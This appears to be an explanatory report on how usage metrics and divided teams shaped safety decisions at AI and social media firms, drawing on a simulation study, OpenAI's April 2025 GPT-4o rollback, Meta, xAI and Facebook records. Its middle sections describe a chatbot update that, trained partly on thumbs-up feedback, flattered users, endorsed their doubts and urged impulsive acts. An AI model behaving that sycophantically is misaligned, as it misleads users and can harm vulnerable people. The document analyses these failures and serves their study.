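Ethiraj and Levinthal used a computer simulation to make the best theoretical case against having every group weigh all the goals that a launch decision affects. They started from the puzzle of why companies constantly tell managers to maximize several things at once, when the economist Michael Jensen had argued that this leaves managers with no way to make a reasoned decision. Marshall Meyer, who studies performance measurement, reported that many companies have 50 or 60 top-level measures.

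The simulated firm makes 24 decisions, each with two options, and divides them equally among four departments. It has one to eight goals. Every decision affects every goal by a random amount between 0 and 1, and the firm's score on a goal is the average over its 24 decisions. Because the computer draws the amounts independently, an option that is good for one goal may be good or bad for another, and the goals are only weakly correlated. In each period, one department tries switching one decision and keeps the switch only if no goal's score falls. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each version for 250 periods and averaged the results of 250 runs.

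With one goal, the firm's score rose from 0.5 to about 0.66. With two goals it reached only about 0.58, and with eight it stayed at 0.5. Managers had plenty of ideas for improvement, but nearly every idea worsened performance on at least one goal.

These figures can be checked by hand when the decisions don't affect one another. A random number between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, and the better of two such numbers averages two-thirds, which accounts for the 0.66. With two goals, a switch has one chance in four of improving both, and when it does, each rises by ⅓ on average, so the firm ends at 0.5 + ¼ × ⅓ = 0.58. With eight goals, only one switch in 256 improves them all, so about 91% of firms with 24 decisions would have no acceptable switch.

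Ethiraj and Levinthal repeated the experiment with 120 links between decisions, so that the effect of one depended on others. With eight goals, the firm still froze. They then tested three ways to give managers less to think about: the whole firm pursued a single goal, the firm changed its goal every so often, or each department had its own goal or pair of goals. All three scored higher than pursuing every goal at once, even though the score still counted every goal. They did about equally well with four goals, but with eight, giving departments different goals worked best because at least one department was pursuing each goal.

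The results held under many changes to the set-up, including more departments, up to 16 goals and occasional large reorganizations. But separate goals helped less when departments depended heavily on one another, because each kept undoing the others' work. The argument also assumes that managers can't combine goals into a single number. Ethiraj and Levinthal concede that the problem would be trivial if managers could. They support the assumption with research showing that people struggle even to add up different kinds of spending. A company that could put a dollar value on a successful attack would have less need to divide its measures, but the groups in an AI company usually lack that figure.

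### Evidence from French manufacturers and car makers

Data from real firms support part of this. Obloj and Sengul (2020), in *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance?*, had unusual data covering both the objectives French manufacturing firms pursued and how the firms then performed. Firms did better on a measure when it was one of their objectives. According to *Content and process*, pursuing extra goals hurt performance on market share, costs and exports, while revenue and margins may have been unaffected because they depend less on the other goals.

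If revenue holds up however many goals a company adds, a long list hurts performance on the other goals, which could include safety. This is speculation, since none of the measures concerned harm to customers. Firms also choose their own goals, and a struggling firm may add more, so a long list could be partly a result of poor performance.

Hu and Bettis (2018) studied car makers, whose engineers pursue safety, efficiency and reliability through the same technology. A heavier frame, for instance, may protect passengers but increase fuel use. *Content and process* summarizes their findings that work on one goal could help or hinder the others, and that this could cause "severe confusion" and stall coordination. When several engineers change a car at once and it improves on one goal but worsens on another, the manufacturer can't easily tell which change caused which effect. Gaba and Greve studied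 a related conflict that airlines face when replacing an unsafe aircraft would hurt profits.

The car study supports Ethiraj and Levinthal's claim that linked decisions make several goals hard to pursue together. But it also counts against their remedy of giving each goal to a separate department, because the car's frame would still affect all three goals. Car makers also have an advantage over AI companies, because crashes are frequent enough to count and crash tests resemble real crashes fairly closely.

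### When one of the goals is to prevent a rare disaster

The case for separate goals looks weaker when one of them is to prevent rare, severe harm. In the simulation, the firm's overall score is a simple average of its scores on each goal. A change that adds 0.10 to each of three goals and takes 0.25 from a fourth therefore counts as progress, because it raises the average by a little over 0.01. That trade is reasonable if the fourth goal is customer satisfaction, but much less so if it is keeping a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

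Averaging also hides how such harm comes about. In the simulation, a good decision in one department makes up for a bad one in another, but in practice one bad decision may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose that each of the firm's 24 decisions has a 2% chance of leaving a dangerous gap, independently of the others. The chance of at least one gap is 38%. If a safety department controls six of the decisions and gets every one right, the chance falls only to 30%, because departments with other goals control the remaining 18.

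The simulated departments also learn immediately and exactly how each change affects their own goal. A safety group that deals with rare harm doesn't get this feedback, and might make a safeguard worse without seeing any effect for years. Ethiraj and Levinthal's result therefore applies better to the parts of safety that a company can test repeatedly, such as how often known attacks succeed.

The freeze may be acceptable for an AI company, even though it wastes easy improvements in the simulation, where the firm starts from random choices. A company that holds back a new model may keep selling the old one, whose risks it already knows something about. Users lose whatever the new model would have done for them, but a rule that blocks doubtful changes might be worth that loss.

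A company could also let each department pursue its own goal but reject any change that makes safety worse. This rule falls between checking every goal and checking only one. Ethiraj and Levinthal didn't test it, but its results are easy to calculate for a firm with four departments, four goals and no links between decisions.

| Rule for accepting a change | Safety score | Score on each other goal | Average |
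|---|---|---|---|
| It must improve all four goals | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| It must improve the department's own goal | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| It must improve the department's own goal without harming safety | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The safety check does not change the average score. It blocks half the changes that the other departments would have made, but each change that passes improves two goals instead of one. The other departments' scores still fall from 0.54 to 0.52, so their managers would have reason to resist the check.

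The rule also requires someone to know how each change affects safety. For a known type of attack, the safety group can rerun its tests after every change and show the result. But the group can only estimate the effect on a harm that occurs in one user in a million, and a product manager with a launch date to meet can reasonably dispute that estimate.

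## When usage figures and safety judgement disagree about a chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had good usage figures, but it felt slightly wrong to some of OpenAI's testers. OpenAI released it, and the model became noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed with them. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

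In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from that week, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training, the tests and the decision in detail.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to a model separately, then combine the promising ones into a single update. In the last stage of training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct, safe or in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Others reflect whether users like the answer.

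The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the model's memory of past conversations, and included fresher data. OpenAI reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter the user. The main signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Two new signals both give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the new signals have a combined weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the scores are

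honest: 0.8 − 0.3w
flattering: 0.5 + 0.4w.

The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds about 0.43. Suppose the engineers test the two new signals separately, one at a weight of 0.3 and the other at 0.2. The honest answer scores higher in both tests, so both changes look safe. When the engineers include both signals, w is 0.5, and the flattering answer scores 0.70 to the honest answer's 0.65.

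OpenAI then tested the finished update in several ways. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

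In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also runs "vibe checks", in which experienced model designers spend a long time talking with a new model, and some of them reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

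Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April. It finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would rely on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" if it had nothing better. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. The commitment makes testers' doubts a formal part of the launch decision, but OpenAI didn't specify how serious a doubt has to be to block a launch or who decides.

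### Counting the users who came back

Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their article describes a product group with a measure that OpenAI's own accounts barely mention.

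Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. The move was controversial among colleagues used to judging a system by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's account lists "usage patterns" among the factors it examines in such tests but does not single out return visits.

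The two versions differ more sharply on the warning. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy before the release. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but left the word out of its formal test report. But if the decision-makers knew about the channel, they overrode an objection much more specific than a vague feeling.

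The restored March version also had the problem. OpenAI's public posts described it as more balanced, but Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March version, had been too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Because HH was available for only a few days, these cases are evidence about ChatGPT in 2025 in general. They can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

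OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unwell people may use chatbots more, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use harms people. But it makes rising usage harder to treat as proof that the product is good for users.

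In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. The new model flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and outside experts judged it safer. Some users found it cold. Four employees said that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, warning that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company tracks whether users return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

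### Why the numbers outweighed the testers

The table combines OpenAI's accounts with the Times's reporting. OpenAI seldom names the team behind a test, so some matches between evidence and groups are inferences.

| Group | Evidence it held | What the evidence left out |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Users preferred HH and came back to it more often | Whether the answers were honest or good for users |
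| Model Behavior | HH felt off, because it was too keen to prolong conversations and validated users too effusively | How many users it would affect, and how badly |
| Safety testers | HH passed the tests that could block a launch | Harm to ordinary users from too much agreement |
| Safety researchers working with MIT | The heaviest users had the worst outcomes | Whether heavy use caused those outcomes, and anything about HH itself |
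| Investigators | Cases of fraud, influence operations and child exploitation | Signs of self-harm or psychological distress |

The product group's evidence was weaker than it looked, because the A/B tests could not serve as an independent check on the new reward signal. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train the model, and the same kind of data was among the measures in the tests. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their reactions will flatter them and then score well when those reactions are measured.

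Invented figures can show how much weight the testers' doubts might have deserved. Suppose that ten of every 100 candidate updates are sycophantic, and that users approve of nine in ten updates whether they are sycophantic or not. The chance that an update is sycophantic is then still 10% after a good A/B result. Now suppose that the testers object to six of the ten sycophantic updates and to nine of the 90 others. When they object, the chance that the update is sycophantic is 6 in 15, or 40%, which would justify a short delay to investigate. But if they objected to half of the 90 others, the chance would be only 12%, and a manager would have reason to discount their complaints. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had been wrong before.

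The rules also gave more weight to metrics than to staff judgement. A failed safety test could stop a launch, but the Model Behavior team could only ask someone to weigh its opinion against figures that otherwise looked good. None of these accounts cites shortened testing as a cause, which was the complaint about GPT-4o's original release in May 2024.

Engineers misjudged how the training changes would combine, an ordinary mistake that could have happened without any conflict between groups, even if every team had wanted an honest chatbot. The lack of a test for sycophancy explains much better why the mistake reached the public. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022 and OpenAI was working on one, so OpenAI could have had one by then.

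Even some of the more serious harms may have been common enough to measure. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people out of 800 million. By the usual statistical standards, an A/B test would need about 34,000 users in each group to detect an update that doubled this share, far fewer than the 157,000 needed to detect a half-point rise in the share of users who return the next day. The calculation assumes that software can recognize the signs reliably and that they appear during the test, though they could take months to appear. Even so, the difficulty of measuring very rare harms doesn't fully explain why the company had no figure for distress.

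There is less evidence that conflict between groups caused the April launch. The employees' accounts show two teams judging the same model differently, which fits local rationality. But OpenAI had both the A/B results and the testers' doubts when it decided, so the division of work alone can't explain why it gave so much weight to the A/B results. No one has reported that product staff wanted a sycophantic model or neglected safety work to get one, though the two-task model would predict this if their rewards depended on usage.

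The conflict is easier to see after the launch, once everyone knew about sycophancy. If OpenAI had gone back to a version earlier than the March one, ChatGPT would have flattered users less but done worse at maths and coding. By October, product managers had a safer model that some users liked less, and a target for more daily users. They could meet the target by making ChatGPT more useful, so the target alone doesn't show that they sacrificed safety. But it gave them a reason to undo some of the changes that made GPT-5 safer, and a better test for sycophancy would reveal that reason without removing it.

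### Meta's reviewers and xAI's small safety team

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters that an internal Meta document allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's staff and contractors used the document, which was more than 200 pages long, to decide what chatbot behaviour was acceptable. According to the document, the groups that might have objected to the rules had approved them: legal, public policy and engineering staff, and the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy.

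The public record does not show a usage figure outweighing a reviewer's doubts in this case. Reuters also reported, from people familiar with the matter, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded product managers for being too cautious with chatbot companions and complained that safety restrictions made them boring. If so, the pressure came from Zuckerberg rather than from a rival subunit. Local rationality may still have played a part. A lawyer might have checked only whether an answer was illegal, and an engineer only whether contractors could apply the rule consistently, while each assumed that somebody else had asked whether it was right. Nobody outside Meta has seen the reviewers' comments, so this remains a guess. A drafting error is also possible, but less likely in a passage that several departments had approved and that included worked examples.

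Reporting on xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggests that groups there had even less room to disagree. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Musk had pushed staff to increase the time people spent actively using Grok, the company's chatbot, and that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Also in February, a former employee told The Verge that Musk saw safety as a form of censorship. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (AFP, 2026) reports that people had used Grok to make fake sexual images of real people, including children, which drew worldwide condemnation.

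A team of two or three people can't test every version of a chatbot, so many of its risks probably went unmeasured, as at OpenAI in April 2025. But OpenAI had a team with a different view and a process for hearing it, whereas xAI's owner, Elon Musk, seems to have chosen both the usage goal and the size of the group that might have questioned it. Much of this reporting relies on former employees, who may have left unhappy. If they are right, Musk's priorities explain more of what happened at xAI than the division of work does.

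### OpenAI's plan for adult content

OpenAI's staff argued about sexual chatbots before the company had a chatbot of its own. In 2020, they debated whether to let Replika, an app for creating AI companions, keep using OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, thought the arrangement was risky because emotionally vulnerable people were relying on the app. Colleagues replied that adults should be free to do as they liked. The companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

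In October 2025, Altman announced on X that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. When people criticized the plan, he answered that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Much of the information about what happened inside the company comes from The Wall Street Journal, as summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Altman had not warned his staff about the announcement, and he made it only hours after OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing. He had also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

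All eight members of the council opposed the plan in January 2026. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, had also objected. Her team wrote the rules and safeguards for how people could use OpenAI's products. According to the Journal's sources, she told colleagues that she opposed the plan and that the company's protections against child exploitation content were too weak. OpenAI dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company accused her of sexually discriminating against a male employee. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said that her departure had nothing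 to do with any issue she had raised. The public evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI dismissed her for objecting. Either way, her objections show that the head of the responsible team opposed the plan while the company was pursuing it.

The dispute differs from the GPT-4o launch because the cautious side had a figure to cite. The Journal reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, the system would class about 12 million of the roughly 100 million weekly underage users as adults, although not all of them would seek out erotic chats. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, puts the error rate at about 10% but applies it to users in general. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio,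 images or video* reports that OpenAI told the Journal its system met industry standards and that no such system could be perfect.

The argument for growth, by contrast, was only a forecast, since the feature didn't exist yet and had no users to count. The plan survived for months anyway, so this case doesn't fit the idea that metrics override judgement very well. Besides an error rate, the safety side needed an agreed limit on it and someone with the authority to enforce that limit. OpenAI's earlier promise to block launches over a model's behaviour was little help, because Altman had announced the feature before the company could test it against any such standard.

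OpenAI first moved the launch of its erotic chatbot from December to early 2026, then postponed it again at the start of March to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users". Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. Reuters' *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026) summarised the report, which described concerns among employees and investors about the effect of sexual AI content on society. OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

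Engineers had struggled with the feature too. They had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content, and when they added it to the training data, the models also described illegal acts that were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for what they considered a "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests that this objection may have been decisive, which is plausible because the advisers' unanimous opposition in January hadn't stopped the plan. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, and that same week it listed them for investors among the main risks to its business. Harm to users had become a financial risk that executives and investors could weigh against expected revenue. But OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, that week, so it may have dropped the adult feature partly to concentrate on its main products.

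The plan still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content for adults, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

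## What social media companies' records show

Facebook's growth and safety staff argued over usage figures years before ChatGPT existed, and far more of their internal documents are public than those of AI developers. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of pages of these documents to Congress and the US securities regulator. Lawsuits against the company, renamed Meta in October 2021, later made more public. Facebook's safety staff worked in "integrity" teams, which dealt with false information, hate speech and polarization. Product managers were responsible for how much people used the site.

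### How Facebook scored a meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second reason in the leaked documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared users might eventually leave.

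Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and gave each action a number of points.

| What a user did | Points |
|---|---|
| Liked a post | 1 |
| Reacted with an emoji, reshared without adding text, or replied to an invitation | 5 |
| Wrote a significant comment, message or reshare, or sent a significant reply to an event | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The weights had some basis. KEYT reports that Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

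A furious comment earned as many points as a friendly one. Suppose a baby photo gets 500 likes and ten long comments, while an insulting post gets 50 likes, 50 angry reactions and 40 long comments from people arguing. Before any multipliers, the photo scores 500 + 300 = 800 points and the insult scores 50 + 250 + 1,200 = 1,500. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about this effect in autumn 2018. One BuzzFeed post about white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them hostile, while its articles on animals and self-care struggled. BuzzFeed had just lost 13% of its traffic, so Peretti had a commercial reason to object, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously.

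The change succeeded by the company's usual measures. In August 2018 tests, time spent fell as predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse.

### Fixes that had to cost nothing

Facebook's integrity researchers found that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2019 they reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from 50% negative posts to 80%, and that the team blamed the algorithm. Politicians have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own tone, and a Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. The company's experiments are better evidence. When engineers reduced "downstream MSI", a boost for posts likely to be shared or commented on further down a chain of reshares,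 false content spread less.

Facebook made that change for civic and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. She wrote in her memo that he was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." About a year and a half later, Facebook announced wider tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

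Zuckerberg's condition works like the safety check in the simulated firm with four departments and four goals, except that it protects engagement instead of safety. When the simulated firm uses such a rule, engagement reaches 0.60 and safety only 0.52. Integrity staff could still make progress under it, but only with fixes that barely reduce engagement.

Some fixes may have reduced harm without reducing engagement. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that from 2017 the ranking formula counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’* describes an employee's warning that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation. By September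 2020, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, an emoji reaction was worth between zero and two points. Facebook eventually cut the angry face's value to zero, and *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* reports that engagement didn't change. If so, the company had tolerated the harm for years without any benefit, and the two groups' goals conflicted less than their managers supposed.

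The dispute over downstream MSI was different because Zuckerberg expected a real tradeoff. Local rationality can explain why the two groups wanted different things from the same formula, but Zuckerberg had the integrity team's findings and decided which goal came first.

### The responsible AI team

Facebook applied a similar test to routine changes. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes how engineers tried each new machine-learning model on a small share of users and discarded it if engagement fell too far. They tested models that ranked posts and models that caught banned content this way, so they could discard a better hate speech detector because people clicked less.

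Hao's article follows Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had spread machine learning through the company and in April 2018 founded a team to study its effects on society. The team later joined the Responsible AI group. One of its early ideas was to hide extreme comments by default, but former employees said that work that didn't help growth struggled to get funding. That September, after President Trump accused technology companies of bias against conservatives, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero and made AI bias the team's priority. The team got more staff and built Fairness Flow, a tool that compares a model's accuracy for different groups of people, but nobody assigned it to change the recommendation models.

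Product teams didn't have to use the tool, and their pay still depended on engagement and growth. Hao also writes that employees learned to drop projects that met resistance, because their reviews and salaries depended on finishing projects. The two-task model predicts this behaviour, although the evidence comes largely from former employees, not pay records.

A third group, the staff under head of global policy Joel Kaplan, checked whether models that detected misinformation affected conservatives more than liberals. If one side posts 300 false stories and the other posts 100, a detector that catches half of each removes 150 from one side and 50 from the other. Under the Responsible AI team's guidelines, that would be fair because the detector treats false stories from both sides alike. Kaplan's staff, as a former researcher described their approach to Hao, would object to the unequal totals.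 Equalizing them would mean leaving up 100 false stories that the detector had caught. The researcher said Kaplan's staff blocked a medical-misinformation detector on these grounds.

Facebook disputed much of this account. A spokesperson said the company had built the Responsible AI team "because it was the right thing to do", and not to protect growth or head off regulation. The spokesperson also said several expert teams shared the work on ranking and misinformation. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, had earlier told Hao that important and poorly defined problems got a dedicated team. Kaplan's spokesperson denied that the blocked projects formed a pattern.

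Hao concludes that everything Facebook did came from Zuckerberg's desire for growth. That claim is too broad to test usefully, since Hao counts even the policy staff's concern for Republican politicians as protecting growth. The policy reviews are better evidence of a conflict among three goals, in which a safety project could pass the engagement test and still fail another group's test.

### Emergency rules for the 2020 election

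Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook executives accepted restrictions they had resisted in ordinary times, which staff called "break the glass" measures. According to NPR (2021), Facebook slowed the growth of political groups, made posts likely to incite violence less visible, and classed the United States as a "high risk location" so that it could delete harmful posts more aggressively.

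Facebook designed its safety measures for the 2020 election to be temporary. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cites an internal spreadsheet showing that the company reversed as many as 22 of them at some point after the election. In early December, it disbanded Civic Integrity, the unit of about 300 people that had monitored misuse around elections, and moved its staff to other teams. Heath's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* describes the change as part of a sweeping reorganization. On 6 January 2021, as rioters attacked the Capitol, users reported posts for inciting violence about seven times as often as in the previous week. Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response* lists some of the restrictions Facebook had already lifted, such as a freeze on comments in certain groups.

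Facebook's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) replied that the company had kept many measures well after election day, even as specific threats levelled off, and that responsibility for the attack lay with the people who broke the law. Both accounts can be true, because Facebook could have reversed 22 measures and kept many others. Nobody knows whether keeping those 22 would have changed what happened on 6 January. The reversals also don't prove that Facebook put engagement ahead of safety, since executives may have believed that the danger had passed.

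The integrity staff's methods also contributed. An internal analysis quoted by Fortune (2021) found that an "early focus on individual violations" had made Facebook miss the harm in the wider network of groups disputing the result. Reviewers who judge posts one at a time can judge each one correctly and still overlook a movement in which most posts break no rule.

Facebook had also promised, once under oath to Congress, to stop recommending political groups. It kept recommending them, and an internal team began investigating only when reporters exposed this in January 2021. The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) attributes the failure to technical miscommunication and decisions by senior managers. Neither conflicting metrics nor a change of priorities is enough to explain a failure like this.

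### What the youth lawsuits revealed

Court records from 2025 and 2026 also cover teenagers' use of Instagram. The fullest are New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which a judge issued in August after two trials. Staff knew from a May 2020 presentation that sending fewer notifications would lead to fewer sessions and therefore less time spent. Witnesses also described an internal report from 2018 that called autoplay and endless scrolling "addictive-like". In August 2022, researchers reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use. According to a 2023 presentation, engagement influenced the ranking of posts especially strongly for teenagers.

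The harm was therefore common enough to show up in Meta's own measurements. Part of the problem was which figures its experiments used. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified for the state, said Meta usually relied on very short experiments, although it could have measured long-term value or asked users more often what they wanted.

Averages can also hide harm. Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* points out that a small share of users accounts for much of the activity and, as a result, much of the most severe harm. The top 1% of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there. If a new feature added 50 minutes a day for one user in 100 and none for the rest, average use would rise by half a minute. An experiment that tracked only the average would give the same result if every user had stayed half a minute longer.

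The plaintiffs' lawyers say that Meta considered making teenagers' accounts private by default in 2020 and estimated that it could lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. The change would also have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day, according to the court filing quoted by The Western Journal. That comes to about 1,300 unwanted interactions prevented a year for each teenage user lost. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the change was worth making, because an unwanted interaction could be a tiresome message or an approach from a predator.

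Scripps News' *Unsealed court docs allege Meta knew for years about harms* reports that Meta told reporters the filing relied on "cherry-picked quotes". Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) says the company made private settings the default for new American users under 16 in 2021 and introduced its broader Teen Accounts in 2024. Meta adopted the protection in stages, so the dispute is mostly about the delay and the reasons for it.

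Measures of safety features can also mislead. In December 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set a new safety reminder kept it on. According to SBS, only 1% or 2% of accounts used the feature, and Mosseri admitted in court that Meta hadn't disclosed this.

Courts have now ordered Meta to pay for some of these decisions. In New Mexico, a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In August 2026, the judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). That is about three hours a day, well below the use of the heaviest 1%. The judge also found that Meta's services had real value for New Mexicans and that other companies shared responsibility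 for the harm.

Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported Meta's deal with 47 states, which later reports valued at up to $18 billion. Florida refused to join. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge declined to overturn a Los Angeles jury's March verdict awarding a young woman $6 million against the two companies. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta then settled with both teenagers in the second Los Angeles trial. In early November, CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reported that Snap, the last defendant, had also settled. That trial produced no verdict, and thousands of similar lawsuits remain.

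The largest penalty, $25 billion, comes from a separate New Mexico case about privacy. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge found Facebook kept making promises after its employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. Facebook had pledged to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified them about two apps out of thousands. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that jurors rejected the state's claims that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content, and that Meta plans to appeal.

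The Los Angeles verdict allows a limited comparison with YouTube, which belongs to Google's parent company. The jury found both Meta and YouTube negligent, and the teenagers in the second trial blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll on several platforms. Companies with different managers and teams had built similar products. Their shared business of selling attention to advertisers would explain the similarity more simply than how Facebook divided its work. But the verdict concerned one user's injuries, so it reveals little about who objected inside YouTube or how its managers responded.

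### What carries over to AI companies

The closest parallel with AI developers is the use of experiments judged by how much people use the product. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o in April 2025 favoured a flattering model, much as Facebook's tests favoured a formula that rewarded arguments. OpenAI's testers had little more than a feeling to support their objection. Facebook's integrity staff had surveys and experiments, but still lost some of the most important internal disputes. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests should catch more problems, but Facebook's record gives little reason to expect that better measurement will settle how to respond to them.

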